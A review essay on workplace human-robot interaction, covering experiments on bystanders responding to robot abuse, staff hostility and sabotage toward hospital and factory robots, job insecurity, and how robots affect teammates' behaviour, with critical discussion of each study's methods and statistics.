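In 2020, Joe Connolly, Vázquez and colleagues at Yale tested whether other robots could prompt people to intervene when someone mistreats a robot. According to IEEE Spectrum, a participant and a confederate built structures from wooden blocks with three Cozmo robots. One robot, marked in yellow, occasionally made mistakes. The confederate called it stupid, pushed its head down, shook it and threw it across the table. Each time, the yellow robot looked sad and shut down for ten seconds.

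Participants were more likely to intervene when the other two robots turned toward the yellow robot and looked sad than when they ignored the abuse. Connolly and colleagues counted strong interventions, such as physically stopping the abuse or saying "Don't do that", and weak ones, such as checking on the robot or telling it that it was all right.

Connolly and colleagues had expected the sad robots to make people feel more empathy, but the questionnaires showed no such effect. The sad robots also did not make people think the yellow robot had suffered worse abuse. Connolly and colleagues offer three explanations. People may have felt empathy without noticing it. The sad robots may have made the confederate seem like an outsider who was harming the group's work, which would make him easier to oppose. Or the robots that ignored the abuse may have made ignoring it seem normal, in which case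 they discouraged people from stepping in more than the sad robots encouraged them to. A third condition with no other robots would have helped distinguish the last explanation from the others.

A simpler possibility is that participants were responding to what the confederate said instead of the robots' faces. In the sad condition, he also remarked that the other robots "looked sad for him", and a person who admits that his behaviour has upset others is inviting a reply. Having him make a similar remark about the yellow robot in the other condition would have tested this.

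The reasons people gave for not intervening resemble those in the earlier experiment. Six said that the robots had no feelings or that the abuse would not break the yellow one. Five felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting the confederate, and two worried about disrupting the task. Nine of these 13 people had been with the robots that ignored the abuse.

Vázquez advises people who deploy robots in public to have them express sadness and shut down for a few seconds when someone mistreats them. She told IEEE Spectrum that this had worked in both experiments. But the yellow robot shut down in both conditions of the Yale experiment, so the experiment could not show whether shutting down helped. In the earlier experiment, shutting down raised distress but did not increase the number of people who acted. Shutting down also stops a workplace robot from working, which would suit a colleague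 who wants it out of the way.

### How people judge the abuse of robots and humans

Witnesses may hold back because they think abusing a robot is acceptable, or because they think it is wrong but don't want a confrontation. Bartneck and Keijsers examined people's moral judgments using two versions of a spoof video by the film company Corridor Digital, in which engineers torment a humanoid robot until it fights back. An actor had played the robot, and animators had then replaced him with a computer-generated machine. With the footage from before and after the replacement, the researchers could show the same acts against a man and against a robot.

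The analysis covered 127 people, of whom 59 saw a man being abused and 68 saw a robot. Each person watched 14 clips, ranging from insults and kicks to gunfire, and rated each act from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"). The average rating was 2.40 for the man and 2.53 for the robot, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.10 to 0.36, so a large gap is unlikely.

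The result is less certain than it looks because the researchers excluded 39 people who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic. With everyone included, people rated abuse of the robot as slightly more acceptable (2.61 versus 2.41, p = 0.076).

The comparison also assumes that both groups used the scale in the same way, but nobody rated both victims. A person who sees only a robot may judge each act against other ways of treating robots, so that "unacceptable" means unacceptable for a robot. It is hard to believe that people consider shooting a man no worse than shooting a machine, and asking the same people about both victims would test this. Participants in Milgram's experiment treated the human victim differently from how participants in the robot version treated the robot.

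In two further clips, the victim fought back. The group that saw a man rated his retaliation at 3.74, and the group that saw a robot rated its retaliation at 2.99 (p = 0.003), although the movements were the same. Those who saw the robot considered its retaliation more abusive, which statistically accounted for the whole difference in ratings.

Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people think a robot deserves protection but has no right to defend itself. They compare this with an earlier study of children, in which slightly more than half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to hurt a robot, while fewer than one in ten objected to owning and selling one. Many people view animals similarly. Alternatively, a violent robot may simply be more frightening than a violent man, partly because of films about robots overthrowing humanity. Under either explanation, a robot that resists a colleague who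 mistreats it risks losing bystanders' sympathy.

### Whether cruelty to robots spreads to people

Some philosophers and researchers worry that people who abuse robots will become crueller to other people. They reason that people respond to robots as social beings, so someone who gets used to kicking or insulting a humanlike machine is practising a way of treating people. If this is true, a team should discourage abuse of its robot even if nobody cares about the machine.

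The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose argument Bartneck and Keijsers discuss, holds that abusing a robot can be wrong because of what it expresses about the abuser's character, even if the robot feels nothing. His argument does not depend on any later harm to people, so evidence about such harm could neither prove nor refute it. The claim that cruelty spreads, by contrast, is a prediction about behaviour and needs evidence.

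The experiments on robot abuse did not test whether people who mistreat a robot then treat other people worse. After the hammering, Bartneck and Hu gave their students a questionnaire and checked that the experience had not upset them. The experiments with energy settings and condescending reviews also ended with questionnaires. The results are compatible with robot abuse making people crueler to each other, having no effect, or making them calmer with each other because they have taken out their anger on a machine.

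A survey could not easily settle the matter either. If it found that people who abuse robots also bully colleagues, the most likely explanation would be that aggressive people do both. To show that mistreating robots leads people to mistreat each other, researchers would have to randomly assign people to mistreat a robot or handle it normally, then record how they treated a human partner who knew nothing about it. Because the worry is about habits, one session would probably not be enough, and ethics boards may be reluctant to approve a study in which people mistreat robots for weeks.

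In newer research, Kim and Ann McGill found that people who see AI as humanlike may come to see humans as more like machines, and then dehumanise and even mistreat them, according to LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*. This is evidence that contact with machines can affect how people treat each other. It does not show that abuse spreads from robots to people, because the cause Kim and McGill identify is the AI's humanlike quality, not cruelty toward it. If they are right, a company that follows the usual advice for preventing abuse and makes its robot more human to win it sympathy might make its staff less considerate of one another.

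Robot abuse could harm a team even if the cruelty does not spread, because a person who watches a colleague hit a robot may be upset or trust the colleague less. Participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment reported distress, and Connolly and colleagues suspect that their own participants began to see the confederate as an outsider. Neither experiment tested whether such feelings would damage a working relationship.

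### From strangers to colleagues

The robot abuse that researchers have studied differs from conduct at work in ways that affect both the abuser and the witness. The drunk man in the car park did not need the security robot, would probably never work with it and did not have to answer to its owner's staff the next morning. A nurse or machine operator works beside the same robot every day, and the employer may try to find out who broke it. Violence for fun should therefore be rarer at work than in a shopping mall, and a colleague who dislikes a robot has reason to mistreat it in less visible ways than kicking it.

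Witnesses at work would also have different reasons for stepping in or staying silent. They know the abuser, so reluctance to correct a stranger would not hold them back. But they have to keep working with that person, who may be their boss, so "not my place" could become a stronger reason for silence. The practical motives that Tan and colleagues recorded should be stronger in a team that depends on its robot, and would disappear in one that considers the robot a nuisance.

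The Yale experiment comes closest to a working team. Two people and three robots shared a task, the abuser was reacting to mistakes, and the abuse interfered with everyone's work. But the participant had only just met the confederate, who was following a script. After the session, the participant would not have to do extra work because of the robot or worry about losing a job to it. Those are two of the main reasons people resent robots at work.

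## Hostility toward robots at work

Staff on medical units resented a hospital delivery robot that staff on post-partum units accepted. Both used the same robot, so a fault in it cannot explain the difference by itself. Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the difference to the patients, whose different needs gave the units different workflows, goals, social dynamics and uses of space.

### One robot in two hospital units

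The robot was a TUG, a box-shaped machine that carried drugs between wards, used the elevators by itself and announced its arrival aloud. It could not detect whether anyone was free to listen. *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, an account of the research for general readers, quotes a member of the nursing staff who swore at it, asked "Can't you see I'm on the phone?" and threatened to kick it in the camera. On the more relaxed post-natal ward, one worker called it "my buddy". Mutlu commented that the robot's fixed social behaviour happened to suit that ward but seemed demanding and attention-seeking in oncology, which was busier and more stressful.

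Urgency also made it harder to help the robot, which ran on a fixed schedule and could not load itself. Boinot (2010), in *A robot as a co-worker?*, explains that oncology workers often had to stop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating room, so there might be nobody to load linen onto the robot when it came. The workers saw it as an inefficient worker that could not respond to an emergency. In the post-natal unit, a maintenance worker who did not transport patients was always there to load it.

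The robot therefore placed different burdens on the two units. According to Mutlu and Forlizzi, staff on the medical units thought its burdens outweighed its benefits. The robot was also less reliable there, because traffic and clutter in the corridors caused breakdowns.

Staff hostility ranged from complaints to violence. Some staff kicked the robot, and more admitted that they had considered it. *This robot stinks!* (Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues, 2017) also reports that nurses on one ward locked it away when they could. Interviewees also felt "disrespected". One stepped aside for patients and found it insulting that the robot "just barrels right on". This fits the theory of computers as social actors, since staff were judging the robot by rules of courtesy that few people would apply to an abandoned trolley in their way.

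The units differed in too many ways for the study to show which difference mattered most. The hospital could have found out by giving oncology its own loader for a few weeks, then taking it away and silencing the announcements there.

### The work of serving a robot

A delivery robot can take up more staff time than it saves. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated deliveries using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German university hospital. In their model, the robot saves a worker the time it takes to carry an item, but a worker spends about two minutes getting the robot under way, and someone has to go to the destination to receive the item. Someone also has to spend two minutes cleaning the robot after it carries a specimen. One mission in 50 has a fault that takes an average of 12 minutes to fix.

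For a specimen, these tasks add about 4.3 minutes to the loading and unloading that any delivery needs, not counting the receiver's walk. At the model's walking speed of 72 metres a minute, a person could carry the specimen about 310 metres in that time. On a shorter trip without elevators, using the robot would take more staff time than carrying the specimen by hand.

The robot may also need help when staff are busy. When the simulated dispatch system forecast staff support and tried to minimise late deliveries, 46% of robot missions began when every transporter (a worker who moves items around the hospital) was busy, compared with 18% when it chose missions at random. A rule that sent a robot only when someone was free to serve it halved the calls to staff and also reduced lateness, mostly because it sent fewer robots. Deliveries were least late when people did all the carrying. Siwek and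 Świetlicka assumed the service times instead of measuring them, so the exact figures matter less than the general problem that a schedule can look efficient but require help from staff who are already busy.

Nurses described the same problem in *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant*, saying it was simpler to take an item straight to the patient than to fetch it, load it into the robot and start the robot from its dashboard. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of 40 studies of robots in hospitals, found ten that described robots falling short of the expected benefits. Several reported that the robots increased workload and errors. Siwek and Świetlicka also cite a seven-month field study on a nuclear medicine ward, where a delivery robot combined with a communication app had no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how stressed they were.

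Staff at shops and restaurants that use delivery robots have taken on similar work. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) reports that they had to load the robots, enter preparation times, split large orders between machines and confirm deliveries in separate apps. If they responded slowly, the delivery platform sent repeated alerts or automated calls. A worker who swears at a robot in these conditions may be angry about the platform's deadlines rather than the robot.

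### Sabotage in a Danish hospital

The clearest account of sabotage comes from the basement of a Danish hospital, which bought mobile robots in 2016 to pull heavy carts of cutlery for its kitchen staff. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) reports that frustrated workers would turn the robots off, lock them in rooms or pour food into them. The researchers interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them kitchen staff, and watched two robots at work.

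The saboteurs included porters, who drove trucks through the same narrow hallways as the robots. The hospital had marked robot lanes at the junctions, but the robots often drove down the middle of the hallway. They moved slowly and stopped whenever they detected a person or object too close. A porter stuck behind one had little room to pass, and the porters got no benefit from the robots.

Many workers did not realise that the robots stopped to avoid harming anyone. They also left boxes in the hallways without knowing that a robot might wait in front of one until its battery ran down. The robots seemed stupid partly because they were cautious and the hallways did not suit them. Explaining this to the porters might have improved their opinion of the robots, but the trucks would still have been blocked.

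The kitchen staff, who were supposed to benefit, mostly gave up on the robots instead of attacking them. Eight of the 16 did the robots' tasks themselves, and Tornbjerg and Kanstrup conclude that the staff had ended up supporting the robots. When a robot failed to finish a task, the staff could not tell whether it had malfunctioned or a person had interfered. They became frustrated with the porters as well as the robots. Hostility toward the robots had therefore strained relations between two groups of colleagues. The laboratory experiments on robot abuse did not test for this effect.

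The interviews took place in May 2020, about four years after the robots arrived, so the hostility was not just a reaction to something new. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup do not count the incidents of sabotage, so it is unclear how common they were. At most ten of the interviewees could have been porters.

Many of the conditions that provoked staff in these two hospitals are still common. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026) draws on 53 hours of observing nursing staff at an American hospital. It lists 78 barriers to using robots and other technology, including constant interruptions and alarms, cramped and cluttered spaces, and devices that could not keep up with the work. Few robots were in use there, so the study shows where hostility could arise but not how often it does. It also describes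 automated medication cabinets as a success, citing evidence that they save an average of 32 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Nurses go to these cabinets when they need something, whereas TUG arrived whether or not they were ready.

Damage to equipment is not always hostile, as one incident in that hospital suggests. The emergency department spent $23,000 tying equipment cables together so that nurses would not take them. Within about two weeks, someone had cut many of them loose with surgical shears. A nurse educator said that nurses put the patient first, even at the expense of other nurses. They were not acting out of anger at the equipment, and a porter who switches off a robot to get a truck past may not be angry at the robot either.

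### Affection and anger in factories

In factories, the same worker may be both fond of a robot and angry with it. *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings* (Sauppé and Mutlu, 2015) studied three American companies that had owned a Baxter robot for four to eight months. Baxter has two arms and a screen that displays a pair of eyes. It moves objects, for example stacks of medical cups from a conveyor belt to a bagging machine. Sauppé and Mutlu interviewed six managers, eight maintenance workers and three operators who worked beside it.

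The operators called Baxter a "friend" or "work partner", and people joked that it was one operator's son. She sometimes wrote on her time sheet that Baxter "was not a team player today". When Baxter beeped and stopped as soon as she turned to look, she wondered if it was doing so on purpose. Another operator told it off when annoyed. Managers and maintenance staff talked about Baxter as equipment, and often called it "monotonous" and "error prone".

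Sauppé and Mutlu attribute the difference to the groups' early experiences. Demonstrations had led managers and maintenance staff to expect a robot that could sense its surroundings and adapt. Baxter could not do this quickly or reliably enough, so they had to fix everything around it in place, and the work may have disillusioned them. Operators knew little about why the work was needed and may have kept their first impression.

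Another possible explanation is that the operators depended on Baxter for both output and company, which could produce warmth and anger together. Depending on robots for safety seems to have had that effect on Carpenter's bomb-disposal technicians. The operators relied on Baxter all day, and one said that when it had a bad day, there were "no numbers getting out" on her job or its job. They learned to follow its work by sound while they did their own, and noticed when it went quiet. On some shifts no other operator worked nearby, and they wished Baxter could chat. Maintenance workers also knew Baxter well, but they dealt with it mainly when it needed programming or repair.

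Both explanations have little evidence, because there were only three operators. Two of them worked at the company that had dressed Baxter in a wig and a jester hat, where joking about the robot was clearly part of the culture. The third worked at a company that had taken its robot off the line for retraining by the time of the visit.

The operators scolded their robots when they were angry, but they also tried to get the problems fixed. One noticed that Baxter sometimes searched badly for objects and asked maintenance to improve its searching. The Danish porters had less reason to ask for improvements, since a robot that pulled carts better would still have been in their way.

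### Fear of losing a job

A robot can make people worry about their jobs even when it works well, and a quiet, fast and reliable one may worry them more than one that gets stuck. *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors* (Yam, Tang and colleagues, 2023) examined this fear in four main studies, two of them experiments.

| Study | Method | Result | Type of evidence |
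|---|---|---|---|
| 185 American metropolitan areas | Archival data | More exposure to robots went with more job insecurity | Correlational |
| Singapore | Preregistered experiment | Exposure to robots increased job insecurity | Experimental |
| Engineers in India | Repeated questionnaires during working life | People with more robot-related insecurity reported more burnout and incivility | Correlational |
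| Online participants | Experiment with self-affirmation exercises | The exercises may reduce the effects of insecurity | Experimental |

The evidence that robots cause insecurity is stronger than the evidence that insecurity causes bad behaviour. Yam and colleagues linked insecurity to burnout and incivility only among the engineers, and the burnout could have caused the insecurity. Bad management could also have caused all three.

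Incivility at work usually means rudeness to other people, such as ignoring or belittling a colleague. If insecurity does cause it, a robot could lead team members to treat each other worse without anyone mistreating the robot, and a manager who looked only for damaged robots would miss the problem.

Yam and colleagues found insecurity even in industries that robots did not threaten, so a worker's fear is not good evidence of a real risk. Machine Design's *The 'Robot Stole my Job' Debate Rages on* describes a test of the self-affirmation exercises with 400 people, which encouraged them to think positively about themselves and their human qualities. Such an exercise might help someone who is worried for no reason, but if a worker's employer is planning to cut jobs, it would address the worry but not its cause.

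Surveys of hotel and restaurant workers have found similar results, but they are also correlational. Washington State University's *Robot-phobia could exacerbate hotel, restaurant labor shortage* (2024) reports that among more than 620 employees, including managers, those who feared losing work to robots felt more stress and were more inclined to quit. The pattern was clearer among people who had worked with robots, so familiarity did not seem to reassure them. Perhaps working with robots made the threat feel real, or perhaps the employers that bought robots also gave staff other reasons to leave.

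Workers can fear robots that also help them. *Co-Working with Machines* (Rosen Research Review, 2026) reports interviews with 42 frontline restaurant workers, who described robots that reduced physical strain and were entertaining but also caused frustration, resentment and worries about replacement.

Employees may take out some of their hostility toward robots on customers. *Understanding service sabotage in employee-robot collaboration* surveyed 332 hospitality employees who served customers alongside robots. Those who collaborated with robots more tended to see them as more autonomous. Employees who saw robots this way tended to feel that robots threatened their identity, and those who felt more threatened tended to commit more service sabotage, which means deliberately giving customers worse service. The link between feeling threatened and sabotage was weaker among employees with a strong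 sense of shared ownership. A survey cannot establish that each step caused the next, and sabotaging service is different from sabotaging a robot.

### Whether close teams resist robots

A team whose members work well together might find it easy to include a robot, or might treat it as an intruder. In *Opening Psychosocial Discussions on Multi-Human-Robot Work Teams*, Nenna, Nannetti and Gamberini (2026) had 18 young adults in six teams of three carry out assembly tasks for a little over an hour. The participants, who never saw a robot, then imagined that one able to do any of the tasks would join their team.

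Nenna and colleagues report that people who had felt a more collaborative climate expected to be less comfortable with the robot and saw it as a greater threat to their role. They suggest that a team that works well has more to lose. If so, managers may find that their closest teams are not the most welcoming to a robot.

The results section contradicts the abstract by linking discomfort and threat to a *less* collaborative climate. But according to the same section, people's general cooperativeness and the team's climate had opposite relationships with threat, which makes sense only if the abstract is right. The word "lower" in the results section is therefore probably a mistake.

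Even without the contradiction, the finding would be tentative because differences between the six teams accounted for about half of the variation in discomfort, so one or two unusual teams could have strongly influenced the result. The participants had also known their teams for just over an hour, and people who dread an imaginary robot may feel differently after working with a real one. Nenna and colleagues present the pattern as a reason for further research.

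### What workers are hostile to

Workers who seem hostile toward a robot may be reacting to how it behaves, the extra work it creates, or their employer's decision to install it. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and trying a remedy is also a way to find out which cause is responsible.

| Object of hostility | Typical complaint | A change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's conduct | It interrupts me or blocks my way | Change its announcements, speed or route |
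| The extra work | I have to load it, watch it and rescue it | Give those tasks to someone with time for them |
| The employer's decision | They bought it to replace us, or never asked us | Give staff a say, or a credible promise about jobs |

The evidence for the first two is the most direct, because hospital workers complained about particular things that robots did and required of them. In oncology the two are hard to separate. An announcement that TUG had arrived was both an interruption and a request for someone to come and deal with it, so a politer announcement would still have left the nurse with a delivery to handle.

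The Danish hospital porters show that a robot's behavior alone can provoke hostility. They sabotaged the robots for slowing traffic, although the robots gave them no carts to load and were not there to serve them. The kitchen staff, who did have extra work, mainly avoided the robots. This suggests that people who gain nothing from a robot may be more willing to damage it than people who hope it will eventually help, but the evidence comes from only one hospital.

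Evidence about how workers react to an employer's decision to use robots comes mostly from surveys that recorded no attacks on robots. *"They" threaten my work* (2025) found that the use of AI service robots in hotels was associated with lower job enthusiasm among frontline staff. This link was mediated by organisational dehumanisation, the feeling that an employer treats its people as replaceable tools. These employees' grievance was with the hotel. People with such a grievance may quit or stop trying, but there is little evidence that they mistreat the robots.

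An employer's decisions can also make workers hostile toward robots rather than toward the employer. The Danish hospital put slow robots in narrow hallways that porters needed, without running a pilot first. The porters directed their anger at the robots, perhaps because the robots stood in the way of their trucks and could not report the porters. Asking workers what annoys them would therefore not always reveal which decision to change.

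### When hostility is a useful report

A complaint is most useful when it identifies a fixable problem. The staff member who shouted at TUG while on the phone had accurately described a design fault, the robot's inability to recognise a bad time to speak. TUG's manufacturer, Aethon, was using Mutlu's findings to improve the robot's design, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*. A hospital that had simply disciplined staff for insulting the robot might have missed this information and left the fault in place.

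Managers can also learn from who complains about a robot. If one nurse dislikes a robot that everyone else on the ward finds helpful, the reason may be personal. If most of one unit resents a robot that another unit likes, the manager should compare the units' work before blaming anyone's attitude. Vandalism for amusement is much less informative, because it would probably continue however well the robot worked.

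Sabotage can hide the problem that provoked it. When porters secretly switched off robots, the kitchen staff saw only another failure, and anyone reading the robots' records might have concluded that the hospital needed better machines when it needed more room in the hallways. Kitchen staff also hid problems by quietly doing the robots' work, because the cutlery still arrived. Employers will learn more if workers can complain openly and someone is responsible for acting on the complaints. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (Tornbjerg Eriksen, 2023), based on fieldwork at three Danish hospitals, recommends a clear division of responsibility for robots and dedicated support staff.

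An accurate complaint about a robot is not always enough reason to remove it. The porters were right that the robots slowed them down, but a robot that reliably spared the kitchen staff from pulling heavy carts might still have been worth keeping. The hospital would then have had to decide how much delay it could fairly ask the porters to accept, or schedule the carts for times when the trucks were not running.

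## How a robot changes the way teammates treat each other

Porters in the Danish hospital sabotaged the robots, which strained relations between the porters and the kitchen staff. A robot can also affect how teammates treat each other even when nobody particularly likes or dislikes it. It may comment on an argument, turn toward a quiet member or hand someone the next part, and people then react to each other as well as to the robot.

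### Responding to an insult

*Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict* (Jung, Martelaro and Hinds, 2015) tested whether a robot could repair the damage when one team member attacks another. In each of 57 teams, two participants and a confederate worked on a problem together. The confederate made either a personal attack or an attack on how someone was doing the task. The robot then tried to repair the situation in some teams and did nothing in the others.

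Jung and colleagues expected the robot to help, but its response to a personal attack made people more aware of the conflict. They think this may be useful, because teams tend to suppress such conflict and the robot made that harder.

More awareness might help a team if its members then deal with the insult, but it might also lead them into an argument they would otherwise have avoided. The experiment had only about 14 teams in each condition, so it could reliably detect only very large differences (about 1.1 standard deviations or more).

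A robot may still be useful for raising problems that people avoid. Some witnesses to robot abuse stayed silent because they felt it was not their place to correct a stranger. A robot has no reputation to protect and does not have to get along with the attacker afterwards.

### Admitting mistakes

People are more likely to reveal something personal after someone else in their group does. Research on human teams suggests that a leader who shows vulnerability increases psychological safety, members' belief that they can take risks and admit errors without the others condemning them. *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability* (Sebo, Traeger and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a robot could have a similar influence.

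In one experiment, 35 teams of three people played a tablet game with Echo, a small humanoid robot. Each of the four players built one section of a railway, and a round failed if any section was wrong. The game secretly withheld pieces so that every player, including Echo, failed twice in 30 rounds. To make failure more embarrassing, the experimenters said that children found the game easy and pointed to a board of high scores that no team could reach.

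Echo commented after every round. In 18 teams the comments were "vulnerable", meaning it admitted mistakes and self-doubt, told stories about its soccer team or made jokes. In the other 17 it gave neutral reports, such as how many rounds remained. After a failed round, the vulnerable Echo might say "Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round", and the neutral one "Error; we did not win that round".

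The table shows how often people did each thing in the rounds when a human player made a mistake.

| Behaviour | Vulnerable robot | Neutral robot |
|---|---|---|
| The person who failed admitted it | 87% | 87% |
| The person who failed apologised | 14% | 14% |
| The person who failed explained why | 71% | 51% |
| A teammate consoled them | 20% | 13% |
| A teammate blamed them | 6% | 12% |
| People laughed together | 31% | 19% |

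The differences in explaining, consoling and shared laughter were only just statistically significant (p was about 0.04 for each). Sebo and colleagues compared 16 behaviours, and chance alone would produce about one such result. They also reported the same odds ratio (3.085) and p-value for explaining and consoling, so one pair of figures is probably a copying error. The odds ratio fits the percentages for explaining better, so the strength of the evidence on consoling is unclear.

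Echo's apologies did not lead people to admit failure or apologise more often. People did explain themselves more, for example by saying they lacked the right pieces, but that could be an excuse as much as a sign of openness. Teams rated psychological safety nearly the same with the vulnerable robot (5.62 out of 7) as with the neutral one (5.53). Sebo and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire, designed for established work teams, did not suit people who had just met.

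Some participants complained that the neutral robot's constant reports on rounds and mistakes stressed them. The neutral robot may therefore have discouraged friendly behaviour, and the vulnerable robot may not have encouraged any. *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Sebo and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to check, because it analyses 51 groups that played the same game, including some in which the robot made no comment after the rounds.

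| Robot's comments after each round | Average talking time per person | Total talk to human teammates, all groups | Total talk to the robot, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 254 seconds | 178 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Neutral | 124 seconds | 83 minutes | 10 minutes |
| None | 120 seconds | 83 minutes | 6 minutes |

People talked about as little when the robot made neutral comments as when it made none, so the neutral comments do not seem to have made people talk less. Vulnerable comments roughly doubled talking time compared with neutral ones, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Almost seven-eighths of the additional talk was between people, so they were not just answering the robot.

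People shared the conversation more evenly when the robot made comments, whether vulnerable or neutral, than when it made none. Each person's share of the group's talk differed from an equal third by an average of about nine percentage points with either kind of comment, and about 17 points with none. Regular comments from a robot may therefore be enough to even out a conversation, whatever the robot says.

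The 51 groups probably include the 35 from the earlier paper. The two papers share four authors, the same game and the same two kinds of comment, and an additional 16 groups with no comments would account for the difference. The result on talking time is therefore safer to treat as a second analysis of one experiment than as a replication.

Neither paper separates the effect of admitting mistakes from the effect of telling jokes. Traeger and colleagues found that people with the vulnerable robot described their groups as more fun and more positive, but not as more supportive. This would be expected if the jokes caused most of the effect. Comparing a robot that only joked with one that only admitted mistakes would help show which mattered.

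### Blaming a teammate

In an experiment by Groom, Chen and colleagues (2010), people taught a robot their personal preferences. The robot performed badly and then blamed the person, the team or itself. People reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them and preferred the one that blamed itself. Sebo and colleagues cite a similar result from Kaniarasu and Steinfeld, who found that people trusted a robot more when it blamed itself than when it blamed its human teammate or the whole team.

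People seem to like a robot that takes the blame, even when the robot is not at fault. Van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf had 60 people play a cooperative game with a humanoid robot that blamed either itself or the person, correctly or incorrectly. People rated the robot more highly when it blamed itself, and the advantage seemed to be greater when the blame was incorrect. They may have resented being falsely accused, or liked a robot that covered for them.

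This gives designers a reason to make robots accept blame for human errors, which could harm a team that needs to learn from those errors, such as a bomb-disposal team reviewing a mission. A robot that took the blame for its operator's mistake might be popular, but the team could end up repairing a robot that worked properly while the operator repeated the mistake.

The experiments by Groom and colleagues and by van der Hoorn and colleagues measured what people thought of the robot, not how teammates treat someone the robot has blamed in front of them. The railway game comes closer because it measured how often people blamed a teammate. They did so half as often with the vulnerable robot as with the neutral one (6% against 12%), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17), and the neutral robot did not name a culprit. A direct test would have the robot blame one member, itself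 or nobody after the same failure, and then record whether the others criticised that member or stopped asking them for help.

### Drawing in quiet members

A robot can affect a conversation without speaking or looking like a person. *Micbot* (2019), by Tennent, Shen and Jung, describes an experiment in which 36 groups of three worked on a problem with a robotic microphone. In some groups, the microphone moved to encourage people to take part in the discussion. In others it moved at random, and in the rest it stayed still.

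The main measure of participation was backchannelling, the brief responses, such as "mm-hm", that show a listener is following. Groups with the engaging microphone spread these responses more evenly among their members than groups with a still microphone did, but not significantly more evenly than groups whose microphone moved at random.

Any movement by the microphone may therefore be enough to make people more attentive to each other, even if it does not respond to who has been quiet. But with only about 12 groups per condition, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the engaging movements. Groups whose microphone moved at random may also have assumed it was turning toward people for a reason.

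### Sharing out blocks and turns

A robot that serves several people has to serve someone first, and people may take its choice as a judgment of them. In *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018) studied this with 62 pairs who tried to build a tall tower from 20 wooden blocks. A robot arm with no face or voice handed out the blocks one at a time, and each person could place only the blocks it gave them.

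A hidden operator had the arm hand out blocks in a fixed order, but the experimenters said that the arm watched and listened to the pair and gave each block to whoever could help most at that moment. Each person received ten blocks in 32 of the pairs, and the split was 13 to seven in the other 30.

Pairs with unequal shares were generally satisfied with their relationship, but less so than the other pairs. They rated it 5.65 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.16. The difference was 0.73 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 1.24, so the effect could be anywhere from small to very large.

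In one video recording, a robot arm created an awkward moment between two participants. One held out her hand for the next block, but the arm gave it to her partner. She pressed her lips together and withdrew her hand. Her partner frowned, then smiled awkwardly at her, and she smiled back.

The pay makes the result harder to interpret. The experimenters told every pair that it had earned an $8 bonus, then paid $4 to each person in the equal pairs, and $6 and $2 in the unequal ones. Pay in proportion to the blocks each person received would have been less unequal, at $5.20 and $2.80. Participants rated their relationship after receiving the money, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been about pay. Asking them before they were paid would have reduced this problem.

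Jung and colleagues also averaged the two partners' ratings, so their results don't show whether the person with fewer blocks was the unhappy one. Because a robot handed out the blocks in every session, the experiment could not show whether a human doing the same would have caused less trouble.

Claure, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, addressed both points, though without a physical robot. They recruited 232 people online to play Tetris in pairs, with an "allocator" deciding which player controlled each falling shape. The allocator was always an algorithm, but the researchers told some pairs that it was a person and others that it was an AI system. It split the turns between the two players either equally or 90% to 10%.

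| Share of turns | Share the players thought they had | Closeness to partner (1 to 7) | Fairness of the division (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 2.73 | 2.81 |
| 50% | 55% | 3.57 | 3.66 |
| 90% | 70% | 3.47 | 3.84 |

Players with few turns felt about 0.4 standard deviations more distant from their partners than players with equal turns did. Players with most of the turns felt about as close as those with equal turns. If the tower experiment followed the same pattern, the whole difference came from the people with seven blocks, whose ratings were about one point lower than those of people in equal pairs.

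The players with 90% of the turns also considered the split at least as fair as players with equal turns considered theirs, and they underestimated how much of the game they had controlled. So a team member who benefits from a robot's choices may not notice that a colleague has reason to complain.

Closeness and fairness ratings did not differ significantly between people who thought the allocator was an AI system and those who thought it was a person. The unequal division seems to have mattered more than who made it. Claure and colleagues also report that the type of allocator affected how dominant a partner seemed, but they describe the effect in opposite directions in the abstract and the results section, so this finding is not usable.

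### Comparison and jealousy in an office

A robot can also seem to give some people more attention than others. Lee and colleagues saw this during a four-month study of Snackbot, a robot about 1.4 metres tall with a moving head and a mouth made of lights. It delivered free snacks to 21 people, mostly staff and graduate students, on one floor of an American university building. Each person could use the service for two months and met the robot nine times on average, for about a minute each time. An operator chose Snackbot's words from prepared scripts.

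Some people grew fond of Snackbot. One was "always sad" to miss a visit, and another sometimes came to campus only because a delivery was due. A third gave it a battery as a farewell present in case it ran out of power, as it had on an earlier delivery. Lee and colleagues did not test whether these people would have accepted a different robot, so their fondness may not have been attachment in the strict sense. Five of the 21 people saw no point in talking to Snackbot, and one of them called it "an ATM that dispenses snacks".

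Snackbot stopped at office doors, where others could hear its conversations, and colleagues began to influence one another's behaviour toward the robot. One woman who used to tell Snackbot to go away became more polite after hearing how nicely a colleague spoke to it. Another participant told Snackbot that someone would probably program it to choose rooms for a tour. An officemate objected that this had "made Snackbot feel bad", and the participant apologised to the robot on its next visit.

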